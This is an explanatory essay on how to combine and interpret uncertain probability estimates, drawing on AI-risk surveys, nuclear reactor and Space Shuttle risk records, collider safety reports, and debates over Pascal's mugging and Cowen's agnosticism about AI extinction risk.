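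One reader replied that the ordinary mean of the same simulations was 9.65%, and that anyone who had to bet should use this figure. Suppose a bettor's chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, both equally plausible, and the bet pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. The mean chance is 25%, so the bet is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a chance of about 9%, which would make the bet look bad. But someone who took many bets of this kind would win a quarter of them and make money.

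The reader was right about betting. A single decision about protection needs the mean probability, as it did for the two dams, even if the mean describes no individual case. A geometric mean would put the new dam's risk at zero, because the dam is probably sound and a sound dam cannot collapse. That would imply that the town should spend nothing to protect it. A fund that accepts the simulations as its own beliefs and must decide once how much protection is worth buying should use the mean, 9.65%, which makes protection worth six times as much as the headline figure does.

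The economist had a better argument for looking at the whole distribution. If the risk is probably under 3% but might be over 50%, a fund should want to find out which before spending a great deal. The reader agreed, but had a reservation about how to divide up the uncertainty. A 10% risk could be an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a 90% chance of 0.1% and a 10% chance of 99.1%. In the second case, safety work looks almost useless if nobody can influence which of the two risks is the real one, because the outcome is nearly settled either way. If safety work can influence that, it may be very valuable.

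### Factors that move together

The simulations also depended on treating the six steps as independent. When someone is uncertain about two factors X and Y, the mean of their product is

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

where the covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive if the factors tend to be high together. Vera's two rockets are an example, because both flights share the same unknown loss rate.

The effect grows with the number of steps. If a pessimist gives each of six steps a 90% probability and an optimist gives each 30%, multiplying each person's own answers gives 53% and 0.07%, which average about 27%. If a simulation instead picks one of the two people's answers at random for each step, the average falls to 0.6^6, or 4.7%. The simulation can combine the pessimist's answer for one step with the optimist's for the next, even though whatever made the pessimist gloomy about one may well apply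 to both. The economist acknowledged that the method was very sensitive to correlated factors and did not find a full remedy.

Multiplying probabilities along a long chain of steps can mislead even when each step has a single value rather than a range. Five steps at 80% each give 33%, and ten give 11%, so a forecaster can lower an estimate by cutting the same story into more steps. Smaller steps should get higher probabilities, but people are reluctant to write down 98%. They also tend to forget that each figure must assume the earlier steps have already happened. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year. The 50% was probably too low for the later stages, because surviving the early ones is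 evidence that a candidate can survive the next, though one win doesn't refute a 2% forecast.

A chain may also leave out other routes to the same outcome. A dam can fail without going through any step on the engineers' list, so multiplying the probabilities of the listed steps gives only the probability of failing in that way. Multiplying is still a good way to notice when a vivid story with many necessary steps seems more likely than it is. A sensible check is to estimate the overall probability directly, then merge some of the steps and see whether the answer changes.

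### Five experts and three answers

Suppose five experts give the probability of some catastrophe as 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. Their mean is 15.2% and their median, the middle answer, is 5%. For the geometric mean of odds, the calculation is

(1/999 × 1/99 × 1/19 × 1/4 × 1)^(1/5) ≈ 0.042

and odds of 0.042 correspond to a probability of about 4.0%. If protection costs a tenth of what the catastrophe would cost, a government that uses the mean should buy it, and one that uses either of the others should not.

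The rules also differ in how much one expert can move the result:

| Rule | Original answers | Lowest answer becomes one in a billion | Highest answer becomes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.2% | 15.2% | 23.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.0% | 0.27% | 6.1% |

The mean is the right rule if you think one of the five experts has the correct model but have no idea which. Each model then gets a weight of one fifth, and the probability of the catastrophe is the weighted average, as with the bent coin. The drawback is that one expert can keep the mean high whatever the others believe. If one of the five answers 50%, the mean cannot fall below 10%.

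The median is useful when some answers may be careless or exaggerated, because making the extreme answers more extreme doesn't change it. For the same reason, it can miss important information. If the experts at 20% and 50% both learned something alarming and moved to 99%, the median would still be 5%.

The geometric mean of odds suits forecasters who are about equally good but weigh much the same evidence differently. Bayes' theorem multiplies odds, so a discovery that is twice as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not should double everyone's odds. With the geometric mean, doubling all five experts' odds before pooling gives the same result as doubling the pooled odds. The mean of probabilities gives 22% if the experts update before pooling and 26% if the update comes after. Defenders of the mean can answer that the discovery should also shift weight towards the experts who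 had expected it, which closes the gap. The more serious weakness of the geometric mean is that it is sensitive to very small answers, so a single expert who says 0% brings the pooled figure to zero.

None of the three rules is right when the experts have separate evidence. Suppose two inspectors each start from a 1% chance that a dam will fail. Each then finds a crack unrelated to the other's and raises their estimate to 5%. Every rule in the table would give 5%, but someone who knew about both cracks should say about 22%. It helps to ask the experts for their reasons before averaging their numbers.

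Pooling other people's opinions is therefore a different task from averaging over one's own uncertainty, and the dispute over the prize essay came partly from doing both at once. The reader who objected to the 1.6% accepted a geometric mean for pooling the experts' guesses for each step, but thought that a forecaster who has adopted the resulting distribution as their own should take its ordinary mean before making a decision.

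### What the AI researchers' averages mean

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected predictions from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The mean of 14.4% and median of 5% often cited in discussions of P(doom) come from a version of their extinction question limited to the next 100 years. Another version, with no time limit, asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% for that version, from 1,321 answers.

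AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10% for the question without a time limit. The median for that question has doubled since the earlier survey, while the mean has risen by only about two points. Comparing the new 18.3% with the old 14.4% would exaggerate the change, because the 14.4% covers only a century.

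The doubling is less dramatic than it sounds because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small group changes its mind. When AI Impacts combined all three versions of the question in the fourth survey, 51% of the 1,489 answers were 10% or higher. If two dozen of those people had said 5% instead of 10%, the combined median would have been below 10%, and the mean would hardly have moved. The mean depends much more on the 26% who gave at least 25%.

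Whom you ask can matter more than which average you use. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered a slightly altered version of the same question before the talks began, and their mean was 50.5%. They had chosen to attend. The researchers in the fourth survey were also partly self-selected, since only about 10% of those invited replied, and Portfolio notes that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

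Wording is another concern. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions assumed the perspective of people who already fear an AI catastrophe, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. On wording, AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that four differently phrased questions about extinction or similar outcomes all had medians of 5% or 10% that year. This is good evidence that no single phrase produced the result, but it doesn't fully answer Dietterich's objection, since all four questions raise the idea of extinction.

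The survey's wording certainly has large effects on other subjects. In the fourth survey, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but it didn't give a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated until 2098. To produce a combined date, an analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps take judgement.

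### Why the nuclear regulator uses means

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to summarize uncertain risk estimates for rules with legal and financial consequences, and its 1986 policy statement on safety goals adopted the mean. One of the goals is that a nearby resident's risk of being killed promptly in a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. The Commission said it chose the mean because cost-benefit analyses usually use it and because it is the correct quantity for comparing risks of death. The expected number of deaths depends on the mean frequency of accidents, not the median. The Commission added that using a mean does not remove the need to understand the uncertainty behind it.

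The same choice applies to requests to change an existing plant, for example by leaving a backup pump out of service for longer. The operator estimates how much the change would increase the yearly frequency of core damage. Under the Commission's Regulatory Guide 1.174, an increase of less than one in a million per year counts as very small, and the staff would not normally consider a request that adds more than one in 100,000 per year.

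Analysts often describe such frequencies with a lognormal distribution, which is symmetric on a logarithmic scale but has a long tail of high values on an ordinary one. If the 95th percentile is ten times the median, the mean is about 2.7 times the median. An increase with a median of 0.5 in a million then has a mean of 1.3 in a million, so an operator who reported the median would seem to meet a guideline even though the mean exceeds it. Using the mean also gives operators a reason to study their equipment, because better knowledge can narrow the distribution, which lowers the mean if the median stays the same.

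According to the guide, analysts should carry the uncertainty through the whole calculation, for the same reason that Vera's two rockets are not independent. If two pumps are identical, the analyst's uncertainty about that type of pump applies to both. With the distribution above, the mean probability that both fail is about seven times what an analyst would get by multiplying the mean probabilities for each pump, even if neither failure causes the other.

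The Commission expects the staff to examine what drives the estimate and to weigh the estimate alongside safety margins and layers of protection that do not depend on the calculation, rather than apply the guidelines mechanically. This matters most when the distribution is very wide. If the 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution is more than about 224 times the median, the mean exceeds the 95th percentile, and at least 95% of the mean comes from the top 5% of the distribution.

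## Tiny calculated probabilities and flawed calculations

An analyst can account for the uncertainty about every pump and valve in the final figure and still get it wrong, because the calculation may contain a mistake. The chance of a mistake rarely matters much when the calculated probability is one in a hundred, but it can matter more than anything in the calculation when that probability is one in a billion.

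### If the argument is sound

Suppose a panel of physicists reports a one-in-a-billion chance that an experiment will destroy the Earth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the panel has only given the chance of disaster if its own argument is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for "the argument is sound". The probability that a reader needs is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

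where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. The panel supplies P(X|A). The reader has to estimate how likely the argument is to be flawed, and how likely the disaster would be in that case. Ord and colleagues use one in a thousand for both:

0.999 × 10^−9 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 1.001 × 10^−6

The result is just over one in a million, a thousand times the panel's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so refining the panel's one in a billion would hardly change the total. Even if the panel had called the disaster impossible, making P(X|A) zero, the reader's answer would still be one in a million.

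P(X|not A) is roughly the credence the reader would have in X without the argument, based only on their other knowledge. It is easy to mistake this for the probability that the panel is wrong about the danger, but a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a mistake could just as well mean that a probability is too high as too low. If the panel had reported a risk of 10%, the same two doubts would lower it slightly, to 9.99%. But when the reported risk is one in a billion, correcting an overestimate can subtract at most one in a billion, while correcting an underestimate can add far more, so the average goes up. If the panel had reported that something was almost certain, the same reasoning would lower the probability.

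Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of any way a falling pencil could end the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to end the world as dropping it, and the two risks cancel. The formula also doesn't make every tiny probability suspect. Lottery organisers can rely on odds far below one in a million because the mechanism is simple and many draws have tested it.

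The formula also applies to the argument of the paper that proposed it. Someone who is 90% sure that readers should take panels' figures at face value, and gives the corrected figure of one in a million only a 10% chance of being right, still gets a probability of about one in ten million, which is a hundred times the panel's figure.

### How often arguments fail

Nobody has measured P(not A) for risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues use error rates in other fields as indirect evidence. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 of the papers in a large biomedical database. One statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Studies of hospitals imply that staff get the dose wrong in 1–2% of cases, although lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature*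 and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

These figures include mistakes of every size, and most of the errors in the journals came from rounding or copying, which seldom reverses a conclusion. One in a thousand is therefore a reasonable guess for P(not A) rather than a measurement, and it could easily be too low for a long argument about unfamiliar physics.

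Risk analysts usually distinguish uncertainty about the model from uncertainty about the numbers that go into it. Ord and colleagues find this too coarse, because it omits plain miscalculation and the failure of the underlying science. They ask whether the theory is adequate (T), whether the model built on it is adequate (M), and whether the calculation is correct (C):

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

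For an asteroid, the theory is a theory of gravity. The model specifies the asteroid's position, speed and mass, and which other bodies to include. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose, so Newton's laws are adequate for most asteroids even though general relativity is more accurate.

History has examples of all three failures. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units where another's expected metric ones. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4–8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin's calculation that the Earth was 20–40 million years old rested on a faulty theory, since nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. Castle Bravo is the most worrying case for a risk assessor because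 its designers were experts in a hard science, knew that lives depended on the answer, and had no reason to suspect that their model was incomplete.

### The collider reports

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in New York State, some people feared it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, and the stars have survived. One influential analysis based on this evidence put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

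Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that analysis. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%. The possibility of a flaw then outweighs the calculated risk unless P(X|not A) is below about one in 1.5 million.

They also identify what they consider an actual flaw in the original argument, which counted Earth's survival as evidence of safety. Tegmark and Bostrom raised this objection when the collider had been running for five years. The episode is not very alarming, because their corrected argument gave a lower risk than the original, and if Thomas is right about survivors, this part of the original reasoning needed no correction.

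The next dispute was over whether the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The safety analysis published in 2008 made three arguments, each meant to hold if the ones before it failed. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped those that cosmic rays make. If they could also lose their charge, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

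Backup arguments are the best remedy for a large P(not A). If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Independence matters as much here as it did for identical pumps. If both arguments rest on the same assumption, and that assumption has a one-in-100,000 chance of being false, adding more arguments that rely on it cannot reduce the remaining doubt below one in 100,000.

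Ord and colleagues were still not satisfied. They imagined limiting the whole experiment to 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, the probability of destroying it would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a flaw was only one in 10,000, P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe given a flaw, would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument.

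A physicist could reasonably object that 0.15% is too high. A flaw in the safety analysis would not itself create a black hole, and we would know that cosmic rays constantly hit the Earth even without the analysis. Ord and colleagues don't claim that P(X|not A) is high, only that "we really have very little idea" of its value. They disagree with the physicist about what to believe about black holes without the analysis.

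### One core melt in 20,000 years

Both colliders ran without destroying the Earth, but that is little evidence of whether the risk was one in a billion or one in a million. Larger calculated probabilities are easier to check. The first thorough attempt to calculate the risk of a nuclear accident was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which took 60 people three years. Beforehand, an official named Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

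The team traced thousands of ways valves, pumps and operators could fail, and estimated that the core of an American reactor would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. They allowed for an error of a factor of five either way, so the rate could be anywhere from once in 100,000 years to once in 4,000. They admitted that nobody could prove the list of accidents was complete, but thought they were unlikely to have missed one that would change the overall risk much.

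By then, reactors of this kind had run for a combined few hundred years without a core melt. With 95% confidence, 300 years without a melt rules out only rates above about one in a hundred per reactor per year. The study's estimate was 200 times lower, and the support for that lower figure came entirely from its analysis.

Three years later, an independent panel reviewed the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found mistakes in both directions and could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. They were sure that a factor of five was too small a margin of error. The data were thin, the team had studied two reactors and applied the results to about a hundred, and it had dealt poorly with the chance of several parts failing from one cause.

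Their worst example concerned three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they drop into the core. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, all three fail together once in a trillion attempts. If instead one failure in a hundred disables all three, the probability is one in a million. The team took the geometric mean of these two extremes and got one in a billion. An ordinary average gives about one in two million, which is roughly 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They preferred to give only upper and lower bounds when models differ that much, as long as the bounds were narrow enough to be useful.

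In January 1979, the chairman sent Congress the Commission's response (Hendrie, 1979). The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and no longer considered the figure for overall risk reliable. It continued to support the method, especially for comparing one design or accident with another. It also told its staff to point out how hard it is to be confident in estimates far below what experience has established.

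Some thought the study had been too optimistic, but Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* judged that the risk was most likely twelve times lower than the study's mean. It did agree that the error bars were too narrow, by a factor of 13.

Two months after the Commission's statement, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, compared the study's prediction with the record since. They counted three accidents with core melting (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. Over the first 4,000 reactor-years, the rate was one per 2,000, ten times the prediction.

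Three accidents are not many to judge by. If the true rate was one in 20,000, the chance of three or more in 15,000 reactor-years was about 4%. The comparison is also rough, because the study didn't cover Chernobyl's Soviet design and Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima as one accident, although three reactors melted down there. Still, the record fits badly with a risk twelve times lower than the study's, which would imply about 0.06 accidents over the period.

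Benjamin and colleagues attribute only one of the accidents, Fukushima, to a danger that analysts already knew about. At Three Mile Island, the operators lacked instruments to show them what was happening, and the study had not allowed for this. At Chernobyl, the operators took actions that risk analyses of the time did not consider. Known dangers alone therefore caused about one accident in 15,000 years, close to the study's estimate of one in 20,000. In the formula's terms, P(X|A) was about right, but most of the accidents came from what the argument had left out.

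### Two losses in 135 flights

Before the Space Shuttle's first accident, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at one in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it closer to one in 100. According to Big Think, the physicist Richard Feynman, who criticised the safety figures after the accident, reported that managers believed "or claimed to believe" their estimate. NASA lost Challenger in 1986, on the 25th flight, and Columbia in 2003. The programme flew 135 times, so it lost a Shuttle on about one in 68 flights.

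The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million on the managers' figure and 39% on the engineers'. Suppose an outsider in 1981 was 99% sure that the managers' reasoning was sound, and accepted the engineers' figure of one in 100 if it was not. The formula gives this outsider a risk of about 1.1 in 10,000 per flight, eleven times the managers' figure. A loss on the 25th flight should have cut the outsider's confidence in the managers' reasoning from 99% to about 11%.

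NASA later estimated what the risk had really been. *Shuttle Risk Progression* describes the method, which applies the final risk model, including everything learned in 30 years of flying, to the Shuttle as it was at earlier dates. Benjamin and colleagues put the resulting risk for the first flight at one in 12. A collectSPACE story gives one in 9 for each of the first nine flights and one in 10 for each of the next 16. These hindsight estimates deserve some doubt too, since the analysts knew which parts had failed. By collectSPACE's figures, NASA had only a 7% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely, as it did, so either the agency was lucky or the figures are somewhat too high.

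Benjamin and colleagues then removed from the model the information gained from the two accidents. They found that just before Challenger, the total risk was about five times what a detailed analysis of the known dangers would have shown. With a total risk of one in 10, such an analysis would have given about one in 50, which is much more accurate than the managers' figure but still leaves out most of the risk.

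Engineers built the early Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets in a hurry, and at first these were about ten times as risky as their known problems implied. For the American Atlas, the figure was about three times. Delta was about as risky as its known problems implied, because its builders started from an older rocket and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Across these programmes, the chance of a loss halved about every 40 flights as engineers fixed each cause they found.

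Both records support the warning that risk calculations leave things out, but the careful calculations were wrong by factors of three to ten, not a thousand. The formula predicts this for calculated risks of one in 50 or one in 20,000, which are large enough that an overlooked danger is less likely to be many times larger. People kept calculating risks after the accidents, and IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* lists greater use of probabilistic risk assessment among the lessons of Challenger.

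### When a high estimate should come down

Doubts about a calculation can also be a reason to lower an estimate. James Smith and Robert Winkler described one such case in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate will on average be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased, because the highest estimate is probably high partly by chance.

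Suppose ten unrelated dangers each have a true probability of one in a million. An analyst estimates each probability, and the estimates are typically too high or too low by a factor of a hundred. The highest of the ten estimates will typically be around one in a thousand, and the lowest around one in a billion. A foundation that looks for the most serious danger will fund work on the one with the highest estimate, and will overestimate its probability a thousandfold. If the ten dangers were instead the risks of competing designs, a company that chose the design with the lowest calculated risk would underestimate that risk a thousandfold.

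Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected before seeing it. Statisticians call that expectation a prior and the adjustment shrinkage. In 2011 Karnofsky applied the idea to charities. He argued that donors should not take a rough calculation literally when it implies that a gift does an astonishing amount of good, because most gifts do not, and a rough calculation is weak evidence that this one is an exception.

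The same can be done with a risk. Small probabilities are easiest to handle as powers of ten, so that one in a million is −6 and 1% is −2. Suppose the prior is a bell curve centred on −6 with a standard deviation of 1, which puts about two-thirds of the belief within a factor of ten of one in a million. A report now arrives with an estimate of 1%. If e is the standard deviation of the report's error on the same scale, Bayes' theorem gives the report a weight of

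w = 1 / (1 + e²)

and moves the centre of the belief to −6 + w × 4, since the report is four powers of ten above the prior.

A rough report with an error of 2 (a factor of a hundred) gets a weight of 0.2 and moves the centre to −5.2, or about 6 in a million. A good report with an error of 0.5 (a factor of about three) gets a weight of 0.8 and moves the centre to −2.8, or about 1.6 in a thousand. The reader's estimate should be 250 times higher after the good report than after the rough one, even though both reports contain the same number.

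These figures are medians. The means, which matter for a single decision about protection, are about 53 in a million after the rough report and 2.7 in a thousand after the good one.

### One rule and different priors

Ord and colleagues raise a reported probability because the report may be wrong, and Karnofsky argues for lowering one for the same reason. Both combine the report with what the reader would believe without it, and give more weight to more reliable reports. The table applies the shrinkage rule to a high reported probability and a low one, with two different priors.

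| Centre of the prior | Reported risk | Centre after a rough report | Centre after a good report |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1% | 6 in a million | 1.6 in a thousand |
| One in a million | One in a billion | 0.25 in a million | 4 in a billion |
| One in a thousand | 1% | 1.6 in a thousand | 6 in a thousand |
| One in a thousand | One in a billion | 63 in a million | 16 in a billion |

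With a single prior of one in a million, the rule lowers a reported 1% and, if the reports are rough, multiplies a reported one in a billion by 250. Two different readers can arrive at 1.6 in a thousand, so the figure alone doesn't show whether a reader thinks such dangers very unlikely but trusts the report, or thinks them less unlikely and hardly trusts it.

In the formula for flawed arguments, P(X|not A) plays the same role as the prior in shrinkage. But the formula treats an argument as either sound or worthless, whereas shrinkage assumes that every report is off by some amount. As a result, the formula lowers high reports less than shrinkage does. If a report of 1% has an even chance of being sound, and the risk is otherwise one in a million, the formula still gives about 0.5%.

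However, that calculation doesn't account for the fact that a surprising result is itself evidence of a mistake. Suppose nine reports in ten are exactly right, and the tenth gives a random power of ten between one in a trillion and certainty. A reader with the one-in-a-million prior who sees a report of 1% should think it only 1.4% likely to be sound, because mistakes produce such figures much more often than real dangers do. That reader should put the risk of catastrophe at about 1.6 in 10,000. If the report is one in a billion, the same reader should think it 32% likely to be sound and put the risk at about one in 100,000.

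Two people who agree about how reliable a report is can therefore still disagree about whether to raise or lower its figure, because their priors differ. Much of the disagreement about the danger from AI looks like this. Someone who starts near 50% needs evidence to conclude that the danger is small, while someone who starts near zero needs evidence to conclude that it is large. Weak evidence leaves both about where they started. Past cases can help to settle the prior for rockets and reactors, but choosing a prior is harder when nobody knows anything relevant.

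### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Shrinkage also may not help if the stakes grow faster than the probability shrinks. Eliezer Yudkowsky named an example of this "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom later retold it as a dialogue. A stranger demands money and promises a fantastic reward using powers nobody else has. The victim thinks the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a quadrillion, so the stranger promises more until the expected gain from paying exceeds the cost. Hardly anyone thinks the victim should pay, but maximising expected value seems to require it.

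One answer is that the victim's credence should fall as the promise grows. This is enough with a bell-curve prior like the one above. Once a promise is a hundred times the centre of the prior, making it ten times larger makes it at least twelve times less probable, so raising the offer weakens the mugger's case. But if the probability only halves with every tenfold increase, the larger promise always has the higher expected value, and the victim could not learn from ordinary evidence which curve is right for claims so far outside experience. Another answer is to put a ceiling on how much any outcome can be worth.

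For most of the estimates people give, concern about extinction is not much like a Pascal's mugging, though critics sometimes describe it as one. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and nuclear regulators already consider probabilities that small for much smaller disasters. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 5% isn't relying on a tiny probability. The comparison is fairer when nobody can defend the probability to within many powers of ten and the argument depends entirely on the size of the stakes.

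Weitzman found a similar problem in the economics of climate change. His "dismal theorem", from *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), starts from our limited data on how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. If the spread of possible outcomes is itself uncertain, averaging over it produces a "fat tail", in which extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse. More data make the tail thinner but do not remove it. When Weitzman combined this tail with a standard formula for how much people lose as they get poorer, the expected loss was infinite.

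In a simplified version, suppose the loss doubles every time the world's consumption halves, and the probability of at least n halvings is 1/n³. For ten halvings, the probability is one in a thousand and the loss is 1,024 units, so their product is about 1. For twenty halvings the product is about 131, and for thirty it is about 40,000. The products keep growing, so the expected loss has no limit, and it would seem that society should pay almost any price to reduce the danger slightly.

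Weitzman did not recommend this. He accepted that the loss must have some upper limit, and argued that the right amount to spend depends heavily on where that limit is set, a dependence that ordinary cost-benefit analysis obscures.

William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only under two special conditions: the tail must be fat enough, and the loss must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition is odd, because after the example's thirty halvings the yearly income of all humanity would be about $100,000, and everyone would have starved long before. If extinction counts as an enormous but finite loss, the expected loss is finite too, and its size depends on the probability of extinction and the value placed on avoiding it.

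## Whether "nobody knows" is a reason to set a risk aside

Nordhaus's reply to Weitzman still requires a probability of extinction, and many people doubt that anyone can supply one for a danger such as AI. Some conclude the danger deserves little attention, while others think not knowing makes it worse.

### An argument from unpredictability

The economist Tyler Cowen takes the first view in his Marginal Revolution blog post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He points out that nobody alive when the printing press appeared foresaw its effects, good or bad, and that the same was true of fossil fuels. He expects AI to be a change of that size, so he thinks nobody can predict its effects beyond the short term. He recommends "radical agnosticism", by which he means treating every specific scenario as fairly unlikely, including those in which everyone dies.

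He also thinks that debating the question makes people too gloomy, because it is easier to describe destruction than to describe how a whole society would adjust to a new technology. Someone who argues about the future from a blank slate will therefore become more pessimistic the longer they go on.

Cowen supports work on alignment and has funded some of it. He also answers the objection that nobody would board a plane with no idea whether it could land. He writes that for most of his readers' lives America has been dominant and technology has changed slowly, but that this calm is about to end with or without AI, so staying on the ground is not an option. He would therefore rather have the benefits of AI, which might include help with other existential risks, and have America lead rather than China.

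This part of the argument rightly compares two uncertain options. A traveller has more reason to board a plane that may be unsafe if his airport is about to flood. But he would still want to know whether the plane or the flood was more likely to kill him, and he can't learn that from agnosticism. Cowen also expects the good effects of AI to outweigh the bad considerably, which is the kind of longer-term prediction he says nobody can make.

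### Three ways to complete the argument

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, criticized Cowen's post in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea how something will go, it will be fine. Alexander put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, so he too thought humanity would probably survive, but he objected to Cowen's reasoning. He could not work out its strongest version, so he tried three and tested them on an imaginary hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth.

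The first version relies on a **base rate**, the frequency of an outcome in past cases. The argument is that things that kill all of humanity are very rare, so without strong evidence we should keep our estimate very low. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains an example of this argument, in which the base rate of human extinction is zero, so any estimate of the danger from technology ought to start from zero. Taken literally, this would make evidence useless. Bayes' theorem multiplies the starting odds by a factor based on the evidence, and zero times anything is zero, so the estimate would stay at zero even after the starship opened fire.

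Starting from a small number avoids this problem, but it is hard to say which past cases count. Alexander imagines one person pointing out that none of about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has killed everyone. Another replies that about a dozen early human species gave rise to a more intelligent one, and that the newcomer wiped out its predecessor every time. Suppose that each list is a series of trials with the same unknown chance of disaster, and that every chance is equally plausible at the start, as with Vera's rockets. After s disasters in n trials, the probability of a disaster in the next trial is

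(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The list of inventions gives a probability of 1/102 (about 1%), and the list of species gives 13/14 (about 93%). Neither list is a good guide, because most inventions could not have killed everyone however badly they went wrong, and early humans did not design their successors. Alexander's point is that someone has to argue for one list over the other, which Cowen had not done and which is as hard as arguing about AI directly.

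The second version is that extinction is only one of many scenarios. The aliens might instead be scientists, missionaries, or traders who need uranium. If there were a hundred such possibilities, the chance that they kill us would be 1%, and adding another hundred would lower it to 0.5%. Alexander replies that the scenarios are neither equally specific nor equally likely.

A pack of cards shows where this version goes wrong. A shuffled pack can be in any of about 8 × 10^67 orders, so every particular order is almost impossible. The chance that the top card is a spade is still 25%, because a quarter of those orders have a spade on top. Similarly, extinction is an outcome shared by many different stories about AI, and its probability is the sum of theirs. That sum could be substantial even if Cowen is right that each detailed story is a distant possibility.

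The third version of the argument is that **nobody has proved the danger**, so we should treat it as zero. Alexander compares this with the start of the Covid pandemic, when some doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people. Nobody had studied this yet, so there was also no evidence that it didn't. He accepts that a lack of evidence sometimes justifies doubt. For example, an untested drug probably doesn't cure cancer, because most drugs don't. Without evidence, we have only what we should have believed at the start, and nobody knows what that is for the starship.

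Alexander also objected to the phrase "distant possibility", which might mean 33%, 5% or 1%. He suspected that it appealed to people because it sounds like both an admission of some risk and a reason not to worry.

### Does total ignorance mean 50%?

Alexander then gave his own rule, that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it a probability of 50%, and that you need a specific argument for any other figure.

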